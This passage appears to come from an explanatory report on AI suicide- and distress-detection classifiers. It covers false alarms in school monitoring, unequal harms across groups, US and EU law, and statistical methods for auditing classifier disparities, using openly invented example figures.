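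These accounts come from people who run or chose the system, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research institute RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, points out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

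The false alarms in these reports range from awkward to upsetting. A sophomore at Vancouver's arts school had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being safe but thought it "a bit much". A Lawrence student was flagged while editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". About one in four students at the arts school set off an alert in a year, compared with about one in ten across the district. That fits the suspicion that classifiers flag creative writing too often, but these rates count all alerts, not only false ones, and the arts students may have needed more help.

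The strongest argument against alerting other people is that users may learn not to disclose. Suppose that one in ten of the 9,985 people whom the invented classifier wrongly flags becomes more guarded. At a base rate of 0.15%, only one or two of those 1,000 people would be at risk at any given time, far fewer than the 1,350 the classifier finds. But monitoring can also silence people it has never flagged. A student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, once she found out about Gaggle, because she was afraid of being called to the office. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround when they know the software is flagging them. If a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk hid their risk for such reasons, the classifier would find 1,080 instead of 1,350.

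A teacher in Durham, North Carolina, promised a student confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. Gaggle, software that the school was trying out, then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. Neither the teacher nor the students in the class knew about the trial. Durham's school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because it had damaged students' trust in adults.

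ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature avoids some of this harm, because adults choose who is contacted and get a warning before any message goes out. But it helps only people who set it up in advance, and Chatterjee (2026) notes in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis.

### Police and involuntary hospital care

If Gaggle sees an imminent danger and nobody at the school answers, it may ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Gaggle says this is rare. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

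The school reports show that an alert can end in involuntary hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalisations followed, about one for every seven alerts. They took place under the Baker Act, a state law that allows an involuntary mental-health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The figures don't separate evaluations that may have saved a life from those that may have been mistakes. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

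In the most extreme case in Lurye's report, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, joked in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the message as a teachable moment. But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the company had little control over what happened after its alert.

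### Why the same alert costs some people more

Whether an alert is worth sending depends on its benefit to someone at risk, *b*, and its cost to someone who is well, *c*. If the probability that the user is at risk is *p*, the alert does more good than harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The values in this table are invented, and only their ratios matter.

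| Response | Benefit if at risk (*b*) | Cost if well (*c*) | Lowest risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Alert to a supportive parent | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Alert to a hostile parent | 10 | 30 | 75% |

In the earlier calibrated example, the company flagged everyone whose estimated risk was 10%. At that risk, an alert to a supportive parent is barely worth sending, and an alert to a hostile one does much more harm than good. If an alert would put even a suicidal teenager in more danger at home, *b* is negative and no level of risk justifies sending it. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help that teenager, who needs the alert to go to someone else.

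Alerts can out LGBTQ teenagers. In the Vancouver documents, at least six students had potentially been outed to school staff after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. That alert may well have been correct, and the harm came from who received the information. ChatGPT's alerts include no transcript, which makes direct outing less likely, but a parent who learns that their child has talked about self-harm will probably ask why, and the answer could out the child.

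This group may also get more false alarms. According to the law-journal article *Beyond the Classroom*, Gaggle has flagged words such as "gay" and "queer". The Knight Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy* cites a Center for Democracy & Technology report that describes the same kind of unwanted disclosure, and also describes content about race being flagged or blocked. The two disadvantages multiply, because the expected harm to someone who is well is the false positive rate times *c*. With the table's values, a teenager with a 2% false positive rate and a hostile parent bears twelve times the expected harm of one with a 1% rate and a supportive parent. *Beyond the Classroom* adds that students without their own device have to use school accounts for everything, so the software monitors more of their private lives.

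When police respond to a false alarm, much depends on how the officer interprets the person's behaviour. An autistic person in distress may avoid eye contact, repeat a movement, or take a long time to answer an instruction, and an officer could mistake any of these for defiance or drug use. US police use force against Black people more often, relative to population, than against white people, so an unneeded welfare check is likely to be more dangerous for a Black user. A visit to a migrant without secure status may bring the household to the attention of the authorities, and the family may be slower to call for help afterwards. These are reasons to expect false alarms to do more harm to people in these groups, but how much more is uncertain. Neither of the Associated Press reports breaks down alerts or their consequences by race or disability.

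The benefit of a correct flag can also differ between users, even when the flag only shows a banner, because some can't read the help it offers. The safety plan that Claude's banner links to was available in nine languages when Anthropic last described it. Arabic, Hindi and Bengali were not among them, though more languages were on the way.

### Laws that reward flagging

California's SB 243 is one of several state laws that push companies to flag more users. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Since January 2026, companies have been allowed to run one only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

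The law, as LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) reproduces it, doesn't require companies to disclose false positive rates or results by group. From July 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. The report may contain only the listed information, so a company couldn't include its error rates, though it could publish them elsewhere. A company using the invented classifier would report 11,335 referrals per million conversations, and a reader couldn't tell from that count whether 1,350 or 10,000 of them were correct. SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which might support a demand for accuracy tests, but the law doesn't define the term.

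New York's law prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Its definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The full article, set out in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), contains no reporting duty, so it does not require companies to report error rates or results by group.

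Neither state penalises an unnecessary referral. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a death after a conversation that led to no referral would strongly support a claim that the protocol was inadequate. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure therefore has a reason to lower its threshold for referral. Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect in January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). One of the newer laws summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) requires "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal thoughts, and public disclosure of the previous year's crisis referrals.

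California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company has to act only if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat". It must then notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

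An earlier version would have produced many more alerts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), linked parents would have received a notice within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any of several harms. The summary lists no exception for dangerous homes. The final wording better protects teenagers with hostile parents, but a company can apply the exception only if it knows about the hostility, and many teenagers won't have mentioned it. A company must also notify a parent when it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the chatbot, and that separate duty has no such exception.

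Adam's Law also prolongs the effects of a mistaken alert. Once a company has notified a parent, it must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm, and it can't delete the child's account in that time. A misread joke could therefore be stored for years. But the law could also reveal disparities, because companies must assess their chatbots for several harms to children, including unlawful discrimination, and submit to independent audits. The risk-assessment rules don't mention error rates, but a company could reasonably include them. These duties begin in July 2027.

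### Alerts that never arrive

Some alerts remain rare despite pressure to flag more. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the results for parental alerts. Testers sent 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. Parents got two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Neither alert was repeated when the sensitive conversations continued.

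More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts in conversations of up to an hour. Fowler, who worked on the test, describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who had cut herself and wanted to go deeper (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026). On another account, a tester wrote about needing to make a plan "to end it". The institute also found that ChatGPT itself failed to make more than one in four of the warranted crisis referrals.

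Two alerts for 251 prompts is less than 1%, but that percentage doesn't measure recall, because a message can deserve a helpline number without justifying a call to a parent, and one alert can cover several messages. At most two of the alerts could have been false, but this doesn't show that the system works well, since a system that never sent alerts would have a false positive rate of zero.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI said that checking a parent's identity can take several hours when accounts are first linked, and that alerts then go out in less than an hour. Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without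 an alert.

The delay could explain many of the missing alerts on the new accounts. It doesn't explain why the two accounts that sent an alert sent no more, since their controls were clearly working. OpenAI may, however, limit repeat alerts on purpose.

The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has written dark fiction or talked about chronic depression for weeks would be more likely to trigger a false alarm than one who has just opened an account, and a teenager who reveals a plan on the first day might trigger no alert.

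## How can a chat classifier be audited for these disparities?

The people who tested ChatGPT for Teens could count only the alerts that reached a parent. A company that runs a distress classifier can log every score, every flag and what happened next. Using those logs and the help of a few clinicians, it could measure a gap in false positive rates between two groups with fairly little work, but a gap in recall is much harder to measure. Researchers have already tried most of the steps of such an audit in separate studies.

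### The decision, the unit and the groups

An auditor has to choose which decision to examine, because one score can lead to several. In ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, a flag triggers a notice to the user, and reviewers decide whether the contact gets a message. If reviewers read one group's chats more charitably than another's, the messages could be unfair even if the notices were fair. The auditor also has to define a true case, including whether fiction about suicide counts.

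An audit can count false alarms by message, conversation or person, and the choice can create or hide a disparity. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of messages from well people in every group, and its errors are independent. It will wrongly flag about 1% of conversations in a group whose conversations run to 10 messages, and about 3% in a group whose conversations run to 30. The disparity is threefold by conversation but absent by message. Counting by conversation suits a banner, which appears at most once every two hours. For an alert to a parent, it is better to count by person over a month or so, since families will remember how often they were alarmed for nothing.

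Clinicians also need the whole conversation to judge what a message means. Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, found that one user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours showed how close the user was to doing it. The company's classifier missed later messages written only in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A rater who saw only those later messages would probably have labelled them harmless.

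The auditor should choose which groups to compare before looking at any results, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a gap somewhere. The auditor can also group chats by type of writing, such as fiction, jokes or factual questions about suicide, which requires no information about users' identities.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest method is to ask users their gender, first language or neurotype in an optional question on the settings page. The people who answer will differ from those who don't, perhaps because they trust the company more. A company could partially check for this by comparing the two groups' flag rates. If the classifier flags 1.0% of conversations from people who answered and 1.6% from people who didn't, the first group is a poor guide to the second. Undiagnosed autistic users would still be counted in the wrong group.

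A panel of consenting users costs more but gives the auditor more information. Members would agree to share their chats, answer questions about themselves and perhaps talk to a clinician, who could judge the person as well as the text. But true cases would be scarce. If 0.15% of members had a conversation about suicidal planning in a given week, a panel of 10,000 would include 15 such members. Members might also write more guardedly because they know someone is reading.

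The third method infers group membership from what people write, and its errors usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose that 5% of users are autistic, and that the classifier's false positive rate is 2% for them and 1% for everyone else. A second model, used to guess who is autistic, correctly labels 80% of the autistic users and wrongly labels 5% of the others. Fewer than half of the people it labels autistic are autistic, so the labeled group's false positive rate is about 1.5%, and the measured gap is less than half a percentage point instead of 1 point.

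That calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both react to blunt or literal phrasing, the second model will label as autistic the same non-autistic people whom the classifier wrongly flags, and the audit will exaggerate the gap. Guessing someone's group from something other than their messages avoids this problem, as when OpenAI guessed gender from first names. Guessing neurotype from the forum where someone posts, as in the study of the AI-text detector, instead confounds neurotype with the forum's topic.

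A company can combine the methods. It can use the panel to measure how often the inference is wrong, separately for flagged and unflagged chats, and then use those error rates to correct the estimate for everyone else.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts the use of some of this information. Its "special categories" of personal data include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health data and sexual orientation, according to the notes to an online copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. An autism diagnosis is health data. Gender, age and language are not special categories, so an audit by gender is legally as well as technically easier. But a chat about suicidal thoughts is probably health data too, so any audit in which clinicians read such chats is likely to need a legal basis for processing them.

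Until July 2026, the AI Act's own permission to use sensitive data to counter bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. It was in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) analysed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. This extension would probably cover most chatbot distress classifiers, because the high-risk fields are areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

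A company may use the data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a test of necessity, which the Council and the Parliament both raised to strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity in January, according to the National Law Review.

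Six conditions apply, and several of them would shape an audit:

- The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job. In practice it should probably run tests with invented messages first and record what they failed to settle.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. An outside auditor may therefore have to send its analysis code to the company and get back only totals.
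- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A yearly audit might have to collect group membership afresh each time.
- The company must limit re-use of the data and apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and record why the processing was strictly necessary.

For these other systems, the article gives permission but states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company that never checks its distress classifier does not breach it. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but according to Cuatrecasas it now starts in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

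A panel may be able to rely on its members' explicit consent, which is a separate legal ground under the GDPR. The GDPR may also change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

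### Who decides which flags were right

The best available labels come from clinicians who read the conversation without knowing the classifier's score or whether it flagged the chat. The auditor should include unflagged chats, because clinicians who are given only flagged ones may work out that all of them were flagged. Blinding clinicians to the user's group is harder. An auditor can delete the sentence "I'm autistic", but the user's writing style can still suggest the group, and the deletion may remove information a careful clinician would want.

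One clinician per case isn't enough. The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's experts, although it concerned chatbot replies, gives a rough idea of how noisy expert labels can be. If each case has a right answer and two clinicians are each right with probability *a*, independently of each other, then

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 71% to 77% means *a* is between about 82% and 87%. A majority vote of three such clinicians would be right about 94% of the time. Real clinicians share training and therefore mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

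Labelling errors can greatly inflate measured precision when true precision is low. Suppose only 15% of a classifier's flags are correct. Clinicians who are right 85% of the time will confirm 85% of the true cases and 15% of the false alarms, so the measured precision will be about 26%. With the three-way vote, it will be about 19%.

Errors like these can also reverse a comparison between groups. If raters are right 85% of the time about group A but only 75% of the time about group B, and true precision is 15% in both, the audit will show a precision of 26% for A and 33% for B. Group B will appear to have fewer false alarms because the raters understand its members less well. This is the main reason to recruit raters who share the users' language, dialect or neurotype, as Dorn and colleagues did for their emotion labels. An auditor could give each chat one rater from the user's group and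 one from outside it, and report how often they disagree.

Raw agreement can mislead when cases are rare. Two raters who each picked a random 1% of chats as dangerous would agree on 98% of them, so auditors should report a statistic that corrects for chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations for how safely the chatbot behaved. After training on a detailed form, the clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, which may have made them more alike than clinicians in general. Even so, in more than a quarter of their disagreements, one clinician chose the best rating and another the worst.

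Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In Slingshot's audit, two psychologists judged whether each of 343 conversations contained any suicidal or self-harm content. They agreed on 97% of them, and by a rough calculation, little of that agreement was due to chance. Such content is easier to judge than how much danger the person is in, so auditors who ask about content will get more consistent labels but learn less about the person.

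### A language model as the judge

An LLM judge can label many more chats than clinicians can. Bentley and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (alpha of 0.81). But four judge models matched only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most harmful category.

Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right. When the researchers ran each judge five times on the same conversations, its alpha with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, well above its agreement with clinicians. As with the repeated sampling of forum posts, extra runs don't remove systematic errors, and an audit is looking for systematic misreadings of one group. The judge may also make some of the same errors as the classifier, particularly if the two come from the same model family. Bentley and colleagues advise against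 relying on one model to evaluate itself, although their evidence of that bias was mixed.

Companies can sensibly use an LLM judge to pick out chats for clinicians to read. If a company wants to use the judge's labels directly, it should first measure the judge's errors against clinicians' labels in each group, because a good average can hide poor results for speakers of one dialect.

### Reviewing flags is enough for false alarms

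To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor seems to need labels for thousands of people who are well. There is a shortcut when true cases are rare. False flags make up a share of all conversations equal to the flag rate × (1 − precision). Dividing by the share of conversations that come from people not at risk gives the exact rate:

FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate).

With a base rate of 0.15%, the divisor is 0.9985, so omitting it barely changes the result. The company already has the flag rate in its logs, and clinicians can estimate precision by reading only a sample of flags from each group.

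Suppose the classifier flags 1.0% of group A's conversations and 15% of those flags are correct. The false positive rate is about 1.0% × 0.85 = 0.85%. If it flags 1.8% of group B's conversations and 20% of those flags are correct, the false positive rate is about 1.8% × 0.80 = 1.4%. A company that compared only precision, the share of flags that are correct, would conclude that the classifier works better for group B, although well people in that group are falsely flagged about 1.7 times as often.

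The approximation can be checked against real data. In *Beyond Simulations*, which reports Slingshot's audit, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label 600 randomly chosen conversations. An LLM judge had flagged 11 of these, 6 of them correctly. The approximation gives a false positive rate of 0.83%, and the exact rate is 0.84% (5 of 594). The base rate in this sample was 1%, several times higher than in a general chatbot.

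The shortcut also requires little clinician review. If clinicians read 200 flags from each group in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.79% to 0.89% for group A and 1.33% to 1.53% for group B, so the gap is clear. These intervals assume that the flag rates are nearly exact, which is reasonable with a million conversations in each group but not with a small panel.

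### Missed cases need unflagged conversations

This shortcut doesn't work for recall, because the missed cases are among the unflagged conversations. The hypothetical classifier from earlier sections misses 150 people at risk in a million conversations and leaves about 989,000 unflagged. A clinician who read 10,000 of these at random would expect to find one or two missed cases.

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues is the largest published search for missed cases in real conversations. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot. They sampled 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share data for research. Ash's classifier triggers a crisis banner, and the chatbot can also give out helplines. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations where the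 judge had found something but the classifier hadn't.

For September, one detection in four runs was enough to send a conversation to review. The psychologists read 276 conversations and found nothing relevant in 231. The company could not sustain that workload, so it required three detections for December. Over both months, the psychologists confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which concerned self-harm.

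Those figures cover only what the judge detected, so the researchers also drew the random sample of 600, which clinicians read without knowing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The clinicians found six conversations with suicidal or self-harm content, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. When a study finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.5% for the 600 conversations.

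That limit is a share of all conversations, not of the people in danger. There were only six true cases, so the actual miss rate could be more than 40% even though none were missed. The judge also caught all six, and the confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%.

The same result would mean almost nothing in a general chatbot. If 0.15% of conversations came from someone at risk, a system that missed every one of them would fail in only 0.15% of conversations, well within the limit. A random sample of 600 conversations would also have a 41% chance of containing no one at risk, and therefore of showing no misses.

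The study's headline measure also makes it hard to see how well the classifier works, because it counts a case as handled if either the banner or the chatbot supplied resources. The random sample suggests that about 1% of the 20,000 conversations, or 200, had relevant content. If the classifier missed 80 of those, its recall was about 60%. The 1% is based on only six cases, so the true recall could be above 80% or far below 60%. Which part of the system helped may not matter to users, but it matters for an audit, because a classifier that missed one group more often would look fair as long as the chatbot made up the difference. Stamatis and colleagues report their results for all users together, so they don't show whether this happened.

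An auditor can search more efficiently by sampling heavily just below the threshold. The September review did something similar. It checked 318 conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice and found none in which the user got no help. But missed cases with very low scores are still hard to find. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations closest to the threshold and find 5 missed cases, which implies about 100 in that band. They then read 2,000 of the other 969,000 and find none. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 1,450 missed cases in that group. If the classifier caught 1,350 people, its recall would be somewhere between 47% and 93%.

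It is better to start with people the company knows from another source to be at risk, such as panel members who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a clinician, and count how many the classifier flagged. This still requires a reference standard that works for each group. The two suicide questionnaires tested with autistic adults do not provide one for comparing them with other people.

### How many conversations?

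For two groups with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For false positive rates of 1% and 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0247 / 0.000025, or about 7,750 verified negatives in each group. A verified negative is a conversation that clinicians have read and judged to come from someone not at risk.

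| What differs | True rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% and 2% | 2,300 verified negatives |
| False positive rate | 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 verified negatives |
| False positive rate | 1% and 1.2% | 42,700 verified negatives |
| Recall | 90% and 80% | 200 true cases |
| Recall | 90% and 85% | 680 true cases |

If three clinicians spend five minutes each on a conversation, reviewing 7,750 conversations takes more than 1,900 hours for each group, while reviewing 200 flags takes 50 hours. The recall rows count true cases, and at a base rate of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 130,000 conversations to contain 200 of them.

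These numbers hold only if every conversation is independent, but conversations from the same person are not. A classifier that misreads one user's humour is likely to misread it again. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* is how strongly their errors are correlated. With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the 7,750 becomes about 14,700. The auditor can also sample one conversation per user, or calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole users instead of single conversations.

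### Overlapping groups

Users belong to several groups at once, so comparing one trait at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate is 2% for men who write in a dialect and for women who don't, and 1% for women who write in the dialect and for men who don't. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 1.5% for men, for women, for users who write in the dialect and for users who don't.

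Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Two genders, four ethnic groups, three languages and two neurotypes make 48 combinations. Comparing each with the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false discoveries on average, even if the classifier were perfectly fair. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a few combinations in advance, for reasons such as those in the research on dialect and autism, and publishing every confidence interval, including those that show no clear disparity. Statistical models that borrow information from larger groups can make estimates for small groups more stable, but they also pull unusual groups towards the average. If the smallest group has 40 flags in a year, having someone read all 40 would serve its members better than reporting a wide confidence interval.

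### Counterfactual pairs

Rates from real chats show that a gap exists but rarely why. A counterfactual pair can test one possible cause. The auditor takes a message from someone who is well, makes a copy with a single change, such as replacing "my wife" with "my husband" in a man's message, and runs both through the classifier. Since the danger is the same in both versions, any consistent difference in the results comes from the change. Omar and colleagues tested emergency cases this way, changing the identity labels.

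Small edits can move a score across the threshold by accident, so the auditor also needs control pairs that differ only by a harmless rewording. An edit changes flags only in pairs whose two versions get different decisions. Suppose the versions in each of 2,000 pairs differ only in whether they include the sentence "I'm autistic". Adding the sentence triggers a flag in 40 pairs and removes one in 15. The net effect is 25 extra flags, or 1.25 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.0 points.

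Pairs need few clinicians and little sensitive data, which also makes them a natural first step under Article 4a. But they measure the effect of stating an identity, and most users never state one. Rewriting a message in another style gets closer to how people differ, but a language model that imitates a dialect or an autistic writer may produce a caricature, and the test would then measure the classifier's response to that caricature. People who write in that style should do the rewriting, or at least reject unrealistic versions.

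### Simulated users

Auditors can also simulate the whole conversation. The most developed example for suicide risk is *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test from Spring Health. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a second model answers up to 35 questions about whether the replies were safe. Clinicians set the mix of 100 simulated users, with 30 at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The users vary in age, gender, money troubles and willingness to disclose. The developers recommend two conversations with each user and put the cost at about $220 for each provider tested.

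VERA-MH would need changes before it could audit a distress classifier. It examines only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or escalation to a human. The ten users at no risk produce 20 conversations, so even if none set off a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 14%. VERA-MH also can't compare ethnic groups, because Belli and colleagues left race out of the users' descriptions and withheld the users' names from the model, fearing it would act out stereotypes. The test exists only in English, and its developers say the users mainly reflect the United States.

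An auditor could adapt the method by simulating thousands of people who are not at risk and running the classifier on their messages. At VERA-MH's price, 7,750 conversations would cost roughly $8,500, so cost is a smaller obstacle than realism. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

Bentley and colleagues checked how well an earlier set of ten simulated users followed their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and in nearly all of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed matched only 36.5% of the time, though most of the misses were by one step on a three-step scale. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5 on average.

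Those results are a serious problem for testing communication style. If a model told to hint at its distress often states it plainly, a classifier that misses hints will appear to catch them. An auditor who asked a model to simulate autistic or Levantine Arabic-speaking users would have the same problem and be less likely to notice it. Clinicians and people from the simulated group should therefore label the conversations by what they contain rather than by the instructions the model was given.

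Even perfectly realistic simulations can't provide a false positive rate for real users, because that rate depends on how often people joke, write fiction or use a particular idiom, which only real chats show. Simulation is better suited to repeated checks. A company can run the same invented conversations before and after an update to see whether the new version treats one style worse, without waiting for real people to receive false alarms.

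### A model results table

A published audit could fit on one page. This example uses invented numbers and 95% confidence intervals. Group B's members share a dialect, and the known cases come from a consenting panel.

| Measure (one month, by conversation) | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Flag rate | 1.0% | 1.8% | +0.8 points |
| Users flagged at least once | 3.2% | 5.1% | +1.9 points |
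| Flags reviewed, and number correct | 200, 30 | 200, 40 | |
| Precision | 15% (11% to 21%) | 20% (15% to 26%) | +5 points (−2 to +12) |
| False positive rate | 0.85% (0.79% to 0.89%) | 1.44% (1.33% to 1.53%) | +0.59 points (0.47 to 0.70) |
| Known cases, and number flagged | 60, 51 | 60, 45 | |
| Recall | 85% (74% to 92%) | 75% (63% to 84%) | −10 points (−24 to +4) |
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.78 | 0.61 | |
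| Implied base rate | 0.18% | 0.48% | |
| Effect of rewriting a message in the dialect (2,000 pairs) | | | +1.25 points (0.5 to 2.0) |

The implied base rate is the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. It is more than twice as high in group B, so part of the gap in false positive rates could come from a real difference in risk, as in the calibrated example earlier. The dialect pairs suggest that the classifier's handling of language also contributes. The low agreement between raters for group B is a reason to have more dialect speakers read that group's flags before trusting the 20%. The recall figures are inconclusive because confirming a gap of this size would take about 250 known cases in each group.

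## Which corrections reduce a disparity, and what do they cost?

In the invented audit, a company learns that speakers of one dialect get more false flags than other users, and perhaps more missed cases. It can change the training data and labels, the training objective, the threshold, the review that follows a flag, or the response. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these corrections on a chatbot's distress classifier. The closest experiments use interviews, clinical notes and survey answers. In many of them, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-served group got worse results.

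### Fixing the labels and the text

Correcting the labels comes first, because developers judge every later correction against them. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of commercial software that selected patients for preventive care. When developers trained such software to predict healthcare costs, it gave white patients higher risk scores than Black patients. Training it to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead reduced the bias. For a distress classifier, the equivalent would be to replace labels based on forum membership with ratings by clinicians, some of whom share the users' dialect or neurotype. This would take many hours of skilled work.

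Developers can also edit the training text. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, trained models to predict anxiety from staff notes on patients at a US children's hospital. The share of cases missed was on average 9 percentage points higher for girls than for boys. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer and more often came from specialist departments. Replacing names and gendered pronouns with neutral words did not narrow the gap, but removing the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary cut it by 27%.

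The gap narrowed in different ways at different ages. Among five-year-olds it fell from 13 points to 2, almost entirely because the model missed more boys (34%, up from 24%). Among 15-year-olds the model missed fewer children of both sexes but raised more false alarms. The published false positive rates, averaged over the five age groups, rose from 37% to 44% for boys and from 36% to 38% for girls. The correction therefore narrowed the gap in misses but widened the gap in false alarms. The models were only about 60% accurate, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

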